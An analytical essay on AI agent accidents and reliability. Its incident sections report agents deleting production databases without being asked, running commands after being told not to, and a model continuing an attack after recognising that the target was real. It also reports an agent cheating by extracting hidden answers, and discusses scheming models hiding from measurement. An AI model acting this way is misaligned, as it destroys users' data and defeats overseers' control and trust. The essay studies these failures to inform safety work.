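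Railway's account differs from Crane's in some respects. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives complete control, but Abdelwahab says the company offered narrower ones and didn't make it obvious which to choose. Crane also believed that the backups were gone. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. He concedes that the design had an important flaw, because customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, while a program's delete command took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

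A Railway customer had run into almost the same problem eleven days earlier. *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a post on the company's support forum, describes how the customer found two volumes attached to one database and deleted the wrong one, which contained the production data. In a second thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window did not cover commands sent this way. Railway's staff therefore knew about the flaw before the agent encountered it. An engineer in a hurry could have lost the data just as quickly, but probably would not have searched unrelated files for a key.

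### Whether the agent was reckless

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent quoted an instruction never to guess and wrote that it had guessed. It had not checked whether other environments used the same volume, and it had not read Railway's documentation. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user explicitly requests them.

If all this is accurate, the deletion was an honest mistake, because the agent was pursuing the goal it had been given and did not know it was about to delete live data. It was also negligent, because the agent could have read the documentation. It would be reckless only if the agent had been aware of a substantial risk. The rule against destructive commands brings the case closer to recklessness, since it was a warning that such commands are dangerous, but the agent may still not have registered that this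 particular volume might hold live data. The rule's wording also leaves a little room for argument, because it concerned commands to git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. Still, no sensible reader would take that omission as permission.

The guess about scope also excuses only part of what the agent did. Even if the volume had held only test data, the agent would still have deleted something without being asked, using a key that nobody had given it for that purpose. Google DeepMind's test separates intrinsic from extrinsic reasons, and both apply here. The extrinsic reason is that the agent lacked a fact about the outside world, because it had not looked up what the volume contained. The intrinsic reason is the model's readiness to delete first and check later, which its designers would surely not endorse. On that test, the deletion looks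 like a mistake partly caused by misalignment.

All of this relies on the agent's own explanation, which is weak evidence of why it acted. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises taking the details "with a grain of salt" for this reason. A language model generates such an explanation after the event, largely from the session record and the question. The damage was already obvious when Crane asked, and models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, so an apologetic confession was likely whatever had led to the deletion. News outlets nonetheless repeated the confession widely. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, for instance, relays the agent's admission that it "guessed instead of verifying".

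The session's log should show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, so anyone with the log can check that part of the confession, but they can't check "I guessed" in the same way. The reasoning the agent wrote before it sent the command would be better evidence of whether it guessed, but Crane's post does not include any. If the agent had noted there that the volume might be in production, "reckless" would be the right word.

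### Other deletions

A similar accident happened in July 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 5. The details come from *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on one developer's Reddit post, so they need some caution. The developer had connected the agent directly to the production database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent ran a command from the database tool Prisma that needs a "shadow" database, a disposable one that Prisma wipes and rebuilds, but gave it the address of the production database. Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated plan, so two did not come back.

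Antipov describes this as an agent mistaking production for a temporary environment. The agent may instead have known it was using the production database but not that Prisma would wipe it, since the command's name, "migrate diff", suggests a harmless comparison. A clear label on the production database would help prevent the first mistake but not the second. Prisma has chosen to change the tool itself. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) announces a version without shadow databases or a reset command, though it is Prisma's own blog post and therefore also an advertisement.

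The agent in this case stopped within minutes, checked for damage, told the developer that the database was destroyed, and took the blame. This was better than Abdelwahab expects of agents, which he thinks tend to keep going after a mistake and can make things worse. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources.

Amazon's case is harder to assess because the parties disagree about what happened. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, which was based on four people familiar with the matter, Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, make certain changes to a system that customers use, and Kiro reportedly decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving an AI tool.

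Amazon rejects this account. It attributes the December interruption to a role with misconfigured access permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It calls the claim about a second event "entirely false". According to GeekWire, Amazon acknowledges only a limited disruption to one service in one region. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, making this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

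The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a misconfigured role explains why a deletion was possible, and the Financial Times's sources describe why one took place. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but would have needed a reason to. Amazon's remedies included requiring peer review for access to production, so that a second person checks before anyone acts. Without seeing Kiro's reasoning, outsiders cannot tell whether it misjudged the consequences, which would be an honest mistake, or correctly foresaw a disruption and accepted it, which probably would not be.

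danilchenko's *AI Agent Guardrails That Work* briefly recounts a July 2025 case in which an agent made by the software company Replit destroyed a founder's database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. If the agent had been told about the freeze, it broke a stated limit. Crane mentions a clearer example from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in the feature that should have held the agent back. Stating the limits is therefore necessary but doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to them.

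### Real targets taken for simulated ones

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests, looking for models that had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The tests asked the models to break into fictional targets. The models were told that everything was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the test environment had left the connection open.

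Each of the three models involved did at first take real systems for simulated ones, as Anthropic had in effect told it to. The instructions also set no limits on where to search, and Anthropic thinks that a clear statement of what was in scope would probably have prevented the incidents. The models differed in what they did once there were signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of them, eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and did not stop for that reason in any of them.
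- Claude Mythos 5 noted early in its run that its plan would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the network was real. It then talked itself back into believing that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof of staging. It never reconsidered.
- An unreleased research model treated its targets as simulated for most of the run, then concluded that one of them was real and stopped.

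Only the research model's run was an honest mistake throughout, and the model corrected it, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Mythos 5 comes close to what some legal systems call conscious negligence, because it foresaw the harm and then persuaded itself that there would be none. Opus 4.7 no longer had the excuse of ignorance once it recognised that a system was real. Its best remaining excuse would be that it believed the real company was part of the exercise. Anthropic says at one point that this belief explains why the model carried on, but elsewhere describes such reasoning in only two of the four runs.

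Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the facts partly support it, because the false belief came from Anthropic's instructions and the company found no model pursuing a goal of its own. Still, it writes that Mythos 5's conduct fell short whatever the model believed about its surroundings, and that it will direct more training at this. It also cautions against reading too much into the newest model's better behaviour, since three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison.

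The evidence here is better than in the PocketOS case because Anthropic's investigators could read what the models wrote while they were acting.

### Why lists of incidents give no rate

Several organisations collect accidents like these. The security company Cyera, for example, advertises 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, none involving an attacker. Such a list doesn't show how often agents cause accidents, because it doesn't include how many tasks they carried out with enough access to do such damage. The 188 accidents would be roughly one in 5,000 if agents did a million such tasks, and about one in five million if they did a billion.

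The count of accidents is also unreliable because it depends on whether someone reports them. The PocketOS deletion became public because its founder was angry enough to write about it, and the Kiro interruption because Amazon employees spoke to a newspaper. Rogelberg (2026) describes another Financial Times report, drawn from internal Amazon documents, of a mandatory meeting in March about several outages, some of them involving AI coding features. The customer who deleted the wrong Railway volume eleven days before the PocketOS deletion left only a support request as a record. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in its incidents, and neither had noticed anything. Less dramatic errors are probably even harder to find. An agent that enters slightly wrong prices could go undetected for months, whereas people notice a missing database within minutes.

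People who compile incident lists also have to decide what to count and when to stop updating. The AI Incident Database files Amazon's denial alongside the press reports about Kiro, and treats sufficiently similar cases as "variants" of a known incident, so the number of entries differs from the number of events. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs another list. The AI-generated summary in its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" as a consequence, although Railway recovered the data.

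Anthropic's review found breaches in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but this is not a reliable error rate. The total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and in most of those the model may never have encountered a real target that it could mistake for a simulated one. Four of the six breaches also came from a single scenario, in which the fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. With a different invented name, the count might have been two. To measure how often agents err, researchers have to choose the tasks in advance, run the agent on all of them and count every failure, including those nobody would have reported.

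## How often agents fail

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, makes this kind of count for software work. It runs an agent six times on each task in a fixed set and records how often the agent succeeds. It also pays skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks and records how long they take. METR uses both sets of results to calculate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long skilled people take. METR expects a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours to complete a two-hour task about half the time. The two hours measure how hard the task is, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents typically finish several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

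The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check its outcome. For each model, METR fits a curve showing how the probability of success falls from near 100% on short tasks to near zero on long ones, then finds the task length at which it crosses 50% or 80%.

### The latest time horizons

Horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It also found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

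The newest estimates are the least certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that METR's task set contains few very long tasks, that METR often had to guess how long those would take a person, and that the best models now complete nearly all the others. In May 2026 METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon has been reported both as 3 hours 6 minutes and, by Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, as 4 hours.

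Later models have been hard to place on this scale. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A failure rate that includes cheating overstates how often the agent makes honest mistakes. METR (2026) based its September capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

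The human times are another source of error, because METR averages only the successful attempts. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but barely changes the doubling times. The trend is therefore better established than any model's horizon.

Agents do much worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks agents on the company's own research tasks. From March to October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

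Naam calculates from such data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. His OpenAI figure already allows for badly specified tasks and broken tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled outsiders, while an expert who knows the system might need only a tenth as long. But METR concedes that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work. An agent that runs a power grid would face missing records and unstated rules, as OpenAI's agents presumably do, though much of its work might be more repetitive and therefore easier.

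### How small errors add up

The chance of failure grows with the number of steps in a task, much as it does with the number of unverified assumptions, because an agent usually needs to get every step right. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. To complete the hundred-step task 99% of the time, it could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

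The formula assumes that the agent never repairs an error. If it catches nine out of ten errors before they matter, a 99% success rate per step is effectively 99.9%, and the agent completes the hundred-step task about 90% of the time. Such recovery is probably one reason agents can complete long tasks at all. But it doesn't help once an agent has taken an irreversible action. After the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume, rereading Railway's documentation could not have undone the deletion.

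In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to METR's results. In his model, task length is the time a person would need, and an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task (a constant hazard rate). The probability of success then decays exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon, *T*, is the half-life. An agent completes a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*T*), and the longest task it completes with probability at least *P* has length *T* × log₂(1/*P*).

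For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, which succeeds on half of the programming tasks that take a person two working days, this means a 4.2% chance of failure in each hour of the task. The agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 5.2 hours, 99% of the time on 14-minute tasks and 99.9% of the time on 1.4-minute tasks.

Both published figures for the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview are below the 5.2 hours that a constant hazard predicts, which suggests that its success rate falls sooner than under a constant hazard. This is weak evidence against the constant-hazard model, because the 16-hour estimate of the 50% horizon is so uncertain. If the 80% horizon is really 4 hours, a constant hazard would put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours, and an error of that size would not be unusual in METR's estimates for horizons this long.

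The choice of curve for extrapolation matters more. In METR's kind of curve, the odds of success fall as a power of the task's length. With horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%, the odds equal 16 hours divided by the length of the task. They are 4 to 1 at 4 hours and reach 99 to 1 at just under ten minutes. The table compares this curve with the constant-hazard model and with a curve through the lower figure for the 80% horizon.

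| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR-type curve, 80% at 4 hours | METR-type curve, 80% at 3 h 6 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 4 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 1 minute | 16 seconds |

The three columns differ by less than a factor of two at 80% and by about a factor of five at 99.9%. No one has taken measurements at 99.9% that could show which column is right.

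### Why extrapolating to high reliability is unsafe

Even the 80% figures are less reliable than they look. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, explains that its curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the data separately. A model that improves on very hard tasks can therefore get a lower 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on easier tasks.

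The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. He found that tasks that take a person between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for the AI systems, so a model is almost as likely to fail a five-minute task as a twenty-five-minute one. The extrapolated 99% horizons all fall inside this range. An operator who limits an agent to ten-minute jobs to make it safer might therefore gain much less than the table suggests.

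METR says it does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, they would have to be very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a bug, even a perfect agent will appear to fail 1% of the time. METR still expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a thousand attempts, testers would need about 3,000 successful attempts in a row, on tasks that closely resemble the job.

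A detail in METR's results also counts against a constant hazard. Its GPT-5 agent had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had been a fair coin toss, six successes out of six would have turned up on only one task in 64. So most of the agent's failures depended on which task it had, and comparatively few on bad luck during the run. (Whether errors scatter like this or repeat also decides how much it helps to run several copies.)

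An agent may succeed far more often on a familiar job than it does on average. But an operator can learn little from a long run of successes about the kind of task on which the agent always fails, and may not recognise such a task when it arrives.

### The Princeton reliability study

An average success rate also hides how an agent fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measured reliability separately, meaning how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs. The group, at Princeton University, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used two benchmarks:

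- GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps.
- τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, including refunds and changes to bookings. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

The researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions. They then had another model write five paraphrases of each task's instructions, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed superficial features of the environment, such as tool names and date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence, and a language model checked the record for broken rules.

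Consistency improved little. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task by how far the agent's success rate is from 50%. An agent gets 1 if it succeeds on all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds on four and 0.04 if it succeeds on three. All the models scored low. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order, and the cost of a run varied widely. At a utility, an agent that handled a fault correctly in a test might handle the same fault differently the following week.

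Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models vary more because they have more ways to attempt a task. The consistency formula may also contribute, because an agent that fails all five runs scores 1, the same as an agent that completes all five. A model that goes from always failing a task to sometimes completing it becomes more capable but less consistent, so a flat consistency score is not always a bad sign.

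Most models scored near the maximum on robustness to broken tools and altered formats. They handled paraphrased requests less well, although the newest models generally did somewhat better than the older ones. This is surprising, since one would expect a failed database connection to cause more trouble than a reworded request. It also matters for honest mistakes, because two operators may phrase the same request differently.

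Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. It has good discrimination if it is more confident about the tasks it completes than about the ones it fails. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. This is a serious problem because an agent needs good discrimination to hand over the decisions it is likely to get wrong.

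The fourth dimension, safety, covers what agents do wrong and how serious it is. Recent models broke rules much less often than older ones on τ-bench, and the most capable model from each company complied best. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. Their severity scale still partly hides that danger, because a low-severity violation gets 0.25 points and a high-severity one gets 1 point, so the worst outcome counts only four times as much as a trivial one.

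They found that two years of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. They acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample, that they tried only one set of supporting software for each, that the language model acting as judge can make mistakes, and that other researchers might choose different metrics. Where possible, they set models to their least random mode, so agents in ordinary use may be even less consistent. Five runs of 26 tasks is also a small sample for a study of safety, because an error that happens once in a thousand attempts would probably not appear in 130.

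### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

One could object that reliability needs no separate study because sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. An agent that completed every task would be perfectly consistent and could correctly claim certainty each time. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind reason similarly when they expect more capable systems to make fewer mistakes.

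Rabanser and colleagues accept the logic but say that it applies only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Below that point, two models with the same success rate can differ in how predictably they fail. An operator can avoid giving a model tasks it always fails if those tasks are identifiable, but not if the model fails on a different set of tasks each time.

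The reply is convincing about today's models, but the Princeton results also partly support Google DeepMind. Rule-breaking, the study's closest measure of harmful mistakes, fell as models became more capable. The weak point is discrimination on GAIA, because as agents fail less often, their remaining failures may not become any easier to spot.

### Failing a task and causing harm

Most failures in these tests would hurt nobody. On METR's tasks, an agent typically fails because its program doesn't work or it runs out of time or computing budget. In the power-grid example, an agent that can't find a way to meet the evening's demand and reports this to an engineer has failed its task but behaved safely. The risk of accidents depends on the rate of harmful actions, which may be a small fraction of the failure rate.

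An agent can also complete its task and still do something dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that correctly changes a booking but skips the identity check because the caller gave a booking reference. The caller was the right person, so no harm followed, and the run would count as a success. They also imagine two file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, and the other has twice permanently deleted shared documents. The two would get the same benchmark score, though no one would consider them equally good.

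An electricity company therefore can't use a 50% time horizon to work out how often an agent will black out a district. The company would need to know how often the agent takes an unsafe action in that job, including when luck prevents the damage. That rate is one input for calculating the risk of a catastrophe.

### Which human error rate to compare

People make mistakes too, so an agent's error rate means little without a human error rate to compare it with. METR's results don't provide one. METR pays contractors to do the tasks, but it uses their work to measure how long a task takes when someone completes it, so a 50% horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that people succeed on every 12-hour task. The contractors also lack the background knowledge that an employee would have.

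Agents do worse when compared with employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. But employees in dangerous jobs have support too. A grid operator has alarms, written procedures and a colleague at the next desk, and all of these affect the organisation's accident record. A fair comparison would be between whole systems, one with a person in the job and one with an agent.

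According to Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably might be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. It would be misleading to justify removing the supervisor by comparing a supervised agent's error rate with a person's.

An agent that makes fewer errors per decision than a human can still make more errors per day. Suppose a human operator makes 20 decisions a day and one serious error in every 1,000 decisions, or one every 50 days. An agent that makes one serious error in every 10,000 decisions is ten times as reliable per decision. But if it makes 2,000 decisions a day, because it is fast and its owner wants finer control, it will make a serious error every five days.

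In the most dangerous work, even a good human record may be too low a standard. As an example of how safety-critical industries set limits, Rabanser and colleagues cite American aviation regulators, who aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Designers meet such targets with backup systems, inspections and years of operating records. A benchmark of a few hundred tasks is too small to show that an agent meets one.

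## Errors that scatter and errors that all copies share

METR's GPT-5 agent failed some tasks on every attempt and others only occasionally. An operator can guard against occasional failures by running several copies of an agent and taking a majority vote. Suppose each of three copies errs 5% of the time on a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a power line can carry more load. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when at least two copies err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. If the copies share every error, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, the same as a single copy.

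Real copies probably fall in between. The middle column of the table assumes that all the copies err together in 3% of cases and that their other errors are independent.

| Copies voting | All errors independent | Three-fifths of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 5% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 3.0% | 5% |

Extra copies quickly remove the scattered errors but do nothing about the shared ones.

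Statisticians similarly distinguish *variance*, how much the answers differ from run to run, from *bias*, how far the average answer lies from the correct one. If an agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 80% of its runs, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, its average score is 0.8. The bias is then 0.2, which squares to 0.04, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The squared bias and the variance add up to the agent's total error of 0.20.

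### The Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask how very capable AI systems will fail. The title refers to a theory from one of the team, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), that more intelligent entities tend to behave less as if they had a single goal. The paper defines *error-incoherence* as the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same errors every time, to 1, where all its errors are inconsistent. The agent in the example above would score 0.16/0.20, or 0.8.

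The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all of which are now old. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, tried to repair real software, and answered questions about AI risk, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question, with a new random seed each time. They also trained small models to imitate an optimisation procedure step by step.

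The models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Since harder questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. Errors were more incoherent in the longer runs, although accuracy was similar. This doesn't fully show that long reasoning causes the scatter, because a long argument may be able to reach more wrong answers than a short one.

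Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate overall. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

Hägele and colleagues tested voting by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but bias did not change. They think averaging answers would often be impractical for agents in the real world, where nobody can reset the situation and try again. An operator could still have several copies vote on a command before sending it, but a long job might need a vote at every risky step.

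Hägele and colleagues forecast from these results that future AI failures may look more like "industrial accidents" than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the system to have. Their blog post gives the example of an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about systems that consistently pursue a badly chosen training goal.

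### The dispute over goals

Critics objected mainly to drawing conclusions about goals from scattered test answers. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that error-incoherence describes only the make-up of the errors. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as highly incoherent, but that wouldn't make it safe. The arithmetic above supports this objection. On a single yes-or-no question scored this way, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so an agent that is right 99% of the time has an error-incoherence of 99%.

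RobertM also argues that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong goal, as when a small model can't follow the optimisation procedure. On RobertM's reading, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models' in most of the experiments. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* adds that randomising is the best strategy in some games, so a perfect player of those games would look incoherent.

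One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the blog post, which the team revised, but defended the paper. He considers the effect of task length extremely robust, and expects measured trends to predict how powerful systems behave better than thought experiments do. He would also prefer RobertM's low-bias model, because any wrong goal it pursued would be less likely to persist from one copy, or one moment, to the next. He thinks scheming against developers would show up as bias, because the system would consistently aim at an outcome they did not want.

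RobertM wrote to another commenter that such a system would look friendly while researchers were measuring it. This seems right, because the method counts only errors that appear in tests. The other commenter defended a more modest conclusion, that a capable system with a wrong goal should usually fail in a consistent way, so scattered failures are weak evidence against that kind of misalignment. The experiments probably can't support more than that.

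The paper's link between bias and misalignment is also misleading for honest mistakes. An agent that never receives the maintenance record may overload the worn line on every run, which is pure bias even though the agent has the right goal. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes between losing track of a warning read earlier, never looking for a fact the agent could have found, and weighing the facts wrongly despite having them all. Only the last is a problem with the agent's values. The post suggests repeating the warning just before the decision, or giving the agent an explicit way to ask for information, and seeing which failures disappear. According to the post, both should help in most cases, but it reports no experiment testing this.

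### One fault in many machines

Whether errors scatter also affects how large an accident can become. Imagine 1,000 substations, each with an agent that mishandles 5% of unusual events. If the errors are independent, a storm that hits every substation will leave about 50 with the wrong settings, and almost never more than 80. If the agents share their errors, about 19 in 20 such storms will pass without trouble, and in the rest all 1,000 agents will make the same mistake. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but only the shared error could take down the whole grid at once. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one fault makes several supposedly separate systems fail together.

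Copies of an ordinary program failed together on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. The update made CrowdStrike's program read data that wasn't there, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million machines. People had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

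In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, under 1% of the world's total, within a few hours. If the same number had crashed at random times over a year, most organisations would hardly have noticed. Spare computers didn't help if they had installed the same update. A company that moves all its agents to a new model overnight takes a similar risk, although a model's errors usually depend on the situation and may not appear everywhere at once. Updating a few agents first would give the company a chance to notice a shared error, provided that the situation that triggers it arises during the trial.

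### Programs written separately

The obvious remedy is to have different people build the copies. Software engineers call this N-version programming: several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system follows the majority. In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a test of whether such programs fail independently. (Leveson is the engineer whose later work on hazard analysis Google DeepMind cites.)

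Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that use radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 test cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the test cases.

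Some of the students made the same mistake without talking to each other. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but at least two students checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They caution that they tested only one small program, and that N-version programming may still work, though less well than the theory predicts. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and the pair responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't show that versions fail independently at the very high reliability life-critical software needs.

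Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five agent systems and 23 models to write 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the programming language seems to have made little difference. Shape of Code counts between 424 and 426 joint failures within each language, so the same inputs probably caused failures in all three.

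Voting still helped. Over the million inputs, a single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. But if the errors had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson, who had used the same specification, did not think it caused them. An ambiguous instruction to AI agents would likewise reach every copy, whichever company made the model.

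### Errors that different models share

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they might share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

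Newer models also tend to make the same errors as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on a general test, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors.

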